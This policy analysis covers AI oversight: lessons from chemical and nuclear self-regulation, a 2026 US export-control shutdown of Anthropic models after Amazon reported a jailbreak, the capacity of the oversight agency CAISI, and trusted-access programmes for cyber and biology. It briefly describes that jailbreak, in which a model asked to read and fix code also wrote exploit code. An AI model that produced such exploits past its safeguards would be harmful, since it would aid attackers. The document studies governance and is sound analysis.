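Outsiders would find it harder to detect a failure involving biology. Hugging Face could monitor its own network and announce the attack without OpenAI's help. If a user got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, only the developer's staff would be likely to notice. Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy.

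### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries tried to govern themselves after a disaster, with very different results. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later in the decade, American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes covering areas such as pollution, accidents and transport. The industry's trade association required its members to follow them, but in the early years it had no independent inspectors and did not punish members that ignored the codes.

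Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies up to 1996, using the toxic emissions records that US law has required plants to file since 1987. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

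Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found a worse result in a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that toxicity-adjusted pollution was about 16% higher at plants whose owners took part than at comparable plants whose owners did not.

The American nuclear industry did much better. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of the other companies, so a chief executive with a badly run plant has to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

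INPO still needed a regulator's backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that the NRC's power in the background was essential to the institute's influence.

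Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the decades after 1979. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much.

AI companies resemble the nuclear operators in a way that helps self-governance, because an accident at one company can hurt them all. After Three Mile Island, every operator knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry. The Hugging Face break-in had a similar but milder effect, leading Anthropic to search its own records and bringing political attention to all AI companies. There are also few enough frontier developers for each to know what the others are doing.

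But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and could often pass the cost of safety on to their customers, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a developer that showed its rivals everything an inspector would want to see could give away its most valuable research. An INPO for AI would probably need inspectors from outside the companies, or strict limits on what inspectors from rival companies could share with their employers.

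The AI industry's current arrangements look more like the early years of Responsible Care than like INPO. The Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry body, shares information but does not inspect or grade its members. The White House accord would add auditors, but no agency backs them with a power like the NRC's to shut down a plant.

King and Lenox also needed legally required data to show that Responsible Care was failing. Every large plant had to report its emissions in the same way, whether or not its owner had joined the program. Nothing comparable exists for AI. A useful equivalent in cyber might require every frontier developer to use a common method to count and report how often its agents leave their test environments.

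Biological disasters, like nuclear meltdowns, are too rare for a count of them to show how safe a company is. INPO therefore inspected how well each nuclear plant trained its operators, maintained its equipment and learned from small faults. An inspector of AI developers could similarly check how a company tests for biological uplift, how quickly it repairs jailbreaks, and whether it has changed a threshold shortly before a launch.

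## Can governments oversee AI competently and fairly

Nuclear plant operators took INPO's inspectors seriously partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a reactor. In June 2026 the US government showed that it had similar power over AI models when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 19 days. Supporters of stronger government powers can cite how quickly officials acted, and opponents can cite how little the officials explained.

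### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed certain cyber and biology questions to an older model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

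Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios.

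At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source said. The company did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

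Officials seem to have wanted the models offline. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Dario Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking them down, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA found its first fixes inadequate.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

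In addition to providing a classifier, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to them, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company fell short. Other governments have needed legislation to impose similar duties on developers, but those laws at least apply to every large company.

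### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lutnick's message was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public proposal or comment period. BIS has often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never used one so broadly.

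*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. This regulation is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadian customers and Anthropic's foreign staff.

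A larger doubt is whether a foreigner who asks a model a question receives an export at all. The model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user gets only an answer. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

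In response, the government could point out that export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a model's working attack code might qualify. The government could also argue that a rival can obtain part of the technology by training its own model on a large number of the original model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

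Three days after the order, Rozenshtein judged the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems closer to the truth, at least for an order that barred all use of a model, not just its dangerous outputs. The legal basis for an order about biological risks would not obviously be firmer. American rules control the technology for producing certain pathogens, but they exempt published information, and much of the relevant biology has been published in journals.

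### Four accounts of the motive

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks (Fortune, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

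Anthropic says Amazon's technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial, but anyone with Amazon's report could test the claim on models already on sale, and the government has published nothing to rebut it.

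Officials may also have worried about which foreigners had access. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. Export controls make more sense as a response to concern about foreign access than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one.

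Others suspect that the export controls were revenge for a contract dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" unless the contract ruled out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had never before given an American business. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls when they arrived. Sacks denied that they had any connection to the dispute.

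Two weeks later, the government also held back an OpenAI model, even though OpenAI's chief executive was on much better terms with the president. This is some evidence that revenge was not the whole explanation. The government probably had several of these motives at once. A written finding with evidence would have let outsiders judge which motives the facts could support.

### The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6

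OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners and that two White House offices, the national cyber director's office and the science office, had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default". The model became available to the public on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions are entirely up to the companies.

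Executive Order 14409 provides a voluntary path for companies. But OpenAI received the request while a government order was keeping its main rival's best models offline, so refusing would have looked risky. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told Congress that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that path. One person familiar with the June decision called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

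The request was still a much better way to limit harm than the letter to Anthropic. It delayed the general release by 13 days, let some partners use the model from the start, and took nothing away from customers who already depended on the model. Its faults were procedural. If officials did approve customers one at a time, a company they refused had no published rule to consult and nobody obvious to complain to.

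### Speed, reasons and appeal

The government took about a day to get from Jassy's call to a worldwide shutdown. The European Commission was still considering whether to open a case five months after the Hugging Face break-in. A one-day response could be extremely valuable if a jailbreak gave users accurate instructions for making a pathogen, because every hour of access might matter.

In June the government sacrificed checking for speed. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. Kessler said that no such review took place before the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require one. The NSA, the Treasury and several White House offices joined the technical talks only after the models were offline.

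A slower decision might also have been narrower. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and went only to selected defenders, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. For two weeks, they lost access to Anthropic's strongest tool for finding flaws. A critic who supports government oversight argues in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the order did not improve safety.

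The government also gave few reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. A company can hardly fix or dispute a fault without a written description of it. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

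Appealing was even harder. Export regulations generally let a company ask the head of BIS to reconsider a decision, but the BIS head's superior had signed this letter. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. An agency can avoid an unfavourable precedent by withdrawing a doubtful order before a judge rules on it.

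### CAISI's money and independence

Most proposals for American oversight rely on CAISI for technical expertise, but it is tiny. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times its funding, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the ratio at about eight. The Associated Press counts only CAISI's regular funding of $10 million a year. Transformer counts $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both ratios imply that AISI receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The larger ratio better reflects the lasting gap, because the loan will run out.

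CAISI has roughly 30 staff (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), and AISI has more than three times as many. The gap matters because tests are expensive. The computing credits alone for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in were worth about 4% of CAISI's regular yearly funding. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

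CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the agency's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Yet the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several flaws that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws that it could not make public, and its earlier work on ChatGPT Agent shows that it can find serious ones.

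CAISI's independence is a bigger worry than its skill. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, SC Media reported in *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, has since run it as acting director. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In the autumn officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

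Some people welcome the closer tie because an agency with the president's attention may get more money and influence. CAISI needs more influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and Transformer reports that its results made little difference to the decision. But Hindustan Times notes that the president has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Staff who know this may hesitate to send him bad news.

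Such pressure is hard to detect now that assessments are no longer published. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable 5, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI supported the shutdown, opposed it or changed its position. Private security firms can partly make up for the lack of published assessments in cyber by testing the same models, but hardly anyone could do so in biology.

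### An unpublished framework

The White House has also kept secret the testing framework it finalised in August, though it has less excuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House still refused to reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

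The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the thresholds too. An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing the timetable, which office decides, or how to dispute a result. Executive Order 14409 does not specify what happens if officials are still worried when the 30 days of early access run out. If the framework does, only the companies that have read it can plan their launches around that procedure.

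Secrecy also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. After the June order, an administration official said that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. They may have had a sound reason, such as better test scores, or they may have changed the standard. A published rule would make it easier to tell which.

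### Officials with an interest in the outcome

The NSA sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and judged Anthropic's repairs in June. It also breaks into foreign computer networks to collect intelligence, so it can use the capability it assesses. Its operations are threatened when others have access to such a model, because defenders will find and close the flaws it relies on. An agency in this position might sincerely conclude that a model needs a longer review or fewer partners, and also benefit from the delay.

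The NSA has faced this conflict before. It reportedly knew of a serious flaw in Windows for more than five years and used it for spying. It is believed to have told Microsoft only after someone stole its attack code. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by June, when the NotPetya malware used the stolen code to spread around the world. Few other public bodies understand cyberattacks as well as the NSA, so its advice is still useful, but its interest in using such flaws is a reason to let someone else make the decisions.

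This conflict is much weaker in biology. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, so no American agency should want a model's help in making one. Officials who fund research on dangerous pathogens might object to restrictions on biologists, but nobody in government gains from keeping a vaccine from the public. If Congress wanted to start with strong review powers in a single field, self-interest would cause fewer problems in biology.

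The Pentagon's interest is more personal, because it wanted fewer limits on military use of Anthropic's models. An official who can threaten a company's civilian sales could use that threat to win a dispute over a military contract. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who called Amodei "a liar" with a "god-complex", now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and is building the system through which developers will report breaches. Even if he never misused a frank report, Anthropic would have reason to fear that he might.

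Companies can also exploit officials. Rasser argues that the June shutdown was set off by one company's private report to a cabinet secretary, which no one had independently validated. That company, Amazon, had reasons not to harm Anthropic. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its researchers had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy told the government. A rival without such a stake could make a similar report with worse intentions.

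### What a statute could fix

Many people who object to the June order still want the government to be able to stop a release. Anthropic says it does too, provided the government follows a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process based on technical facts. Two days before the letter, Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests for cyber, biological and other severe risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

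Rasser proposes a review agency built on CAISI, with a 30-day review before release. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. It would have to give written reasons within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The response would also have to be proportionate to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, while only the most serious threats would justify an emergency order.

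Under such a law, the agency would have had until about 15 June to establish whether Amazon's jailbreak gave users anything that other models did not. If Anthropic is right about the facts, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while the company trained its new classifier. Waiting 72 hours could be too long for biological risks, so the law could let officials block a narrow set of biological requests immediately.

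Published criteria would help officials treat companies alike. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for jailbreaks that measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure. A government should not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it will judge, but it could use a similar one to explain its decisions. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could already use a holding category for newly controlled items to publish a general control on models with certain abilities, although this would not settle whether remote access is an export.

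Kessler doubts that more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials do need some discretion, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, but they can follow a fair procedure without exposing secrets. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president decided. A similar rule would have given Anthropic something in writing to respond to.

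Even a good statute would leave some problems. Rasser wants fixed terms for the agency's leaders, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of two agencies, so a president might still be able to remove them. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. And if Commerce could still send is-informed letters about AI models, an official could use them to bypass the new procedure. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the statute the only way to stop an American model, or at least require export orders to meet the same standards.

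### Britain and the European Union

AISI shows how much a government can gain from money, some openness and good connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI is less independent of politics than its reputation suggests. It belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI companies to Britain, and no statute protects it from a minister who dislikes its findings. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, so the British system has a similar conflict of interest in cyber. The conflict does less damage in Britain because AISI cannot block anything.

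Developers facing the EU's AI Office have the procedural protections that Anthropic lacked in June. Before fining a developer under the AI Act, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are partly why European enforcement is slow.

The AI Office also has difficulties with expertise and independence. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of frontier models, since the office also promotes the use of AI and supports European research. It is part of the Commission, which wants European AI companies to succeed and has to consider its trade relations with Washington before acting against an American developer.

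Neither body could have done much about the June order. The Commission can force a model off the European market but cannot keep one there. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". The order covered all foreign nationals, including AISI's British staff, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

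## Who should decide who may use the most dangerous capabilities

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous. Trusted access schemes try to sort users by who they are and what they plan to do. AI companies designed the schemes now in use, but American officials have a growing say in who gets access.

### From identity check to withdrawal

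Applicants first prove who they are. OpenAI requires individuals applying to Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, to be adults with a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The key stops a thief with a stolen password from using the access, though it doesn't show that the account holder has good intentions.

The applicant then states a purpose. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the work described in their approved applications, such as vaccine development. Anyone can write a respectable purpose on a form, but the statement becomes more useful later, because a reviewer who knows that a laboratory studies plant enzymes can notice when someone there starts asking about human viruses.

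An institution usually has to take responsibility for the user too. OpenAI asks customers seeking biology access to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees the access. Customers must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the terms, which gives a university good reason to monitor its own staff.

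The company next decides how much to unlock. It can make an ordinary model refuse less often, or give the applicant access to a specialised model that is closed to other customers. It normally keeps records of use to check for abuse. Those records are sensitive because a security team's questions can reveal unrepaired flaws in the systems it protects. Approval for Daybreak does not by itself entitle a customer to "zero data retention", under which OpenAI would keep no copies.

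Finally, the company can withdraw access. OpenAI may suspend a biology customer at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. Withdrawal comes too late for someone who already has dangerous instructions, so a biology scheme has to rely more on checks made before access is granted.

### Glasswing, Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders its Mythos Preview model. Quartz (2026) reports that about 50 organisations took part at first, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

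This is a sensible way to ration a few hundred places, since one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But it leaves out defenders whose systems matter only to one town. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such capabilities. It runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safeguards for security professionals.

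OpenAI takes applications for its cyber programme. It began the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme now has two levels above ordinary use, Blue and Red. Blue users get fewer refusals from several models but not from the newest and strongest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

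OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-sciences research. In April, OpenAI limited it to American companies and other organisations with enterprise accounts, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved staff. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery and Research, and a separate plan for laboratories at American universities. Under its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI also gives selected developers and governments free use of the model for work such as disease surveillance.

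| Programme | Who can get in | What they can use | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects, about 200 by June 2026 | Mythos Preview | Finding and fixing flaws in important software |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the Astra models | Authorised break-in tests and writing code that exploits flaws |
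| Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | An older Rosalind model, with stricter monitoring | Everyday research, including planning experiments |
| Rosalind Research | A limited set of organisations, after further review | The newest Rosalind model | Advanced biological research |

### What early access gave defenders

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners counted these themselves and have kept most of the details private. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The better model presumably explains much of the increase, but Mozilla may also have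 searched harder.

In a separate search, Anthropic used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 severe flaws. Six independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them. They found that 91% were real and that 62% were as severe as the model had rated them. If that 62% held for the rest, there would be nearly 3,900 severe flaws in total. That estimate would be too high if the firms had started with the most convincing reports.

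Repairs lagged far behind reports. Maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, of the roughly 530 severe flaws Anthropic had told them about. Most of the flaws were still within the customary 90 days for a repair, so the share patched should have risen since. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Paying maintainers to make repairs might therefore protect more people than adding another large company to the partner list.

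In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures whose details it withholds. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but it could let a government agency inspect the full list and say publicly whether the totals are accurate.

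The benefits also depend on what partners are allowed to tell others. Rep. Josh Gottheimer argued in May that no contract should stop a partner from warning others about an urgent cyber risk, Quartz reports.

Biology has no comparable tally. At its launch, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in a benchmark of laboratory research. In a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above 95% of human experts at predicting what RNA sequences do. OpenAI reported these results itself, and they come from test questions, so they do not show that anyone developed a vaccine sooner. A virologist whom OpenAI refused access to GPT-Rosalind in April could use GPT-5.4 instead and was probably only modestly worse off, though the newer Research models may have widened the gap.

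### What government could add

A company can compare an applicant's face with a passport photograph, but a government can check the passport against its own records. Governments also hold criminal records and intelligence about front companies that buy for foreign weapons programmes. They could use this knowledge without revealing it if a developer sent officials the applicant's name and the officials answered only yes or no.

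American gun dealers have used such a system since 1998. The dealer sends the buyer's details to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which usually answers within minutes and does not tell the dealer why it refused someone. The system runs more than 20 million checks a year, so vetting hundreds of thousands of cyber defenders seems feasible. Its main weakness is that the dealer may generally go ahead with the sale if the FBI has not answered within three business days. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 bought his gun that way. Allowing access by default when a check is late might be reasonable for a cyber tool but would be reckless for a tool that helps people work with dangerous pathogens.

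Officials can also give some defenders priority for access. Whether a developer wants to do the most good per customer or to earn revenue, it will choose the makers of popular software over a 25-bed hospital. A health ministry could decide that every hospital gets access before any marketing company.

Even an accurate check will refuse many honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply to a scheme and 100 of them mean harm. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the others would turn away 90 dangerous people and 999 honest ones. The honest applicants need a way to challenge the decision. OpenAI tells refused Rosalind applicants to follow the decision notice or contact its support staff, and it describes no independent appeal. A government could set up a panel to hear appeals, with members cleared to see the secret evidence.

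### Choosing partners under Executive Order 14409

Section 3(b)(iii) of Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". These partners would get early access, which is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Joint selection could work well, because a developer knows whose software many people depend on and officials know which applicants are suspect. But the order does not specify who proposes names, what qualifies a partner, or who decides if the two sides disagree. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a hospital left off the list could not use the order to sue. The company and officials might also blame each other for the hospital's exclusion.

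Section 2(c)(iii) of the order directs CISA to help small operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". However, developers do not have to give these operators access to the models.

The framework that officials completed in August seems to have left the main question open. Axios reported that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, and that officials from several offices would carry out the reviews. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies wanted trusted-partner status but could not tell how to get it. The framework covers only closed models and does not restrict open ones after release.

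Government officials may already have the final say over who gets access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) cites a July CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. This does not fully contradict the report, since officials could let a company decide whether to release a model and still veto names on its partner list.

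The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and continuing collaboration. A large bank can negotiate over such requests, but a small security firm would probably have to accept them or give up its place as a partner.

### The Select Agent Program

The United States already licenses people and laboratories to handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. The health and agriculture departments run the Select Agent Program, which covers about 60 of them, including anthrax and the Ebola virus. Congress introduced controls on transfers in 1996 and greatly expanded them after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

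A laboratory must register before it can hold one of these agents. It names a responsible official, lists the agents and the rooms, and submits safety and security plans. Inspectors also visit. Registration lasts up to three years. Everyone with access must give fingerprints to the FBI, which checks criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Federal law bars several groups, including people under indictment for a serious crime and most nationals of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's reliability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. Anyone refused can appeal in writing.

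In a 2010 study, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues measured what this did to research by examining published papers on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, when the government was also spending far more on the subject. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding as before, and scientists left the field faster than in a comparison field without the controls. Some of the extra money went into new buildings and training, so the rules may not account for the whole increase in cost. Even half that increase would be very expensive if a government applied similar rules to every biologist who uses AI.

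The program also has trouble stopping insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He died in 2008 before trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the killer would have passed almost any check on identity, purpose and employer, and he kept his laboratory access for years after the attacks.

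Some of the program would transfer well to AI. A scientist with approval to work on Ebola has already passed an FBI check, so a developer could accept that approval as one proof of trustworthiness. Monitoring should also be easier, because a developer can record every question sent to a model on its own servers, while nobody can watch every vial in a freezer.

Other parts of the program would fit AI models badly. Only a little over 200 organisations are registered, and many scientists who could use a biological model, such as those who design proteins on computers, never handle a listed pathogen. The program also regulates agents on a list, whereas a model can answer questions about unlisted viruses. Governments could reserve the full checks for a narrow set of tasks, such as help with recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and exempt the rest of biology. Cyber has no equivalent of the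 registered laboratory because a skilled defender can work from any laptop. Checks there would have to focus on the person and on permission from the network's owner.

### A water utility's contractor

A two-person security firm that protects a water utility serving 8,000 people might want to find out whether an intruder could reach the equipment that controls the pumps.

Glasswing's selection rule would not favour such a small utility. The firm could apply for Daybreak Blue, which would help it review code and recognise malware. To write code proving that a flaw is dangerous, it would need Red, which requires it to apply as an organisation and pass stronger checks. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and a firm with one small client may do poorly on that measure.

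If OpenAI admits the firm, the firm may test the utility's network only with explicit permission. It may not give the utility access to the tool or build the tool into a service for clients. OpenAI directs firms with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme, but a contractor works only for clients, so it may be unsure which programme applies.

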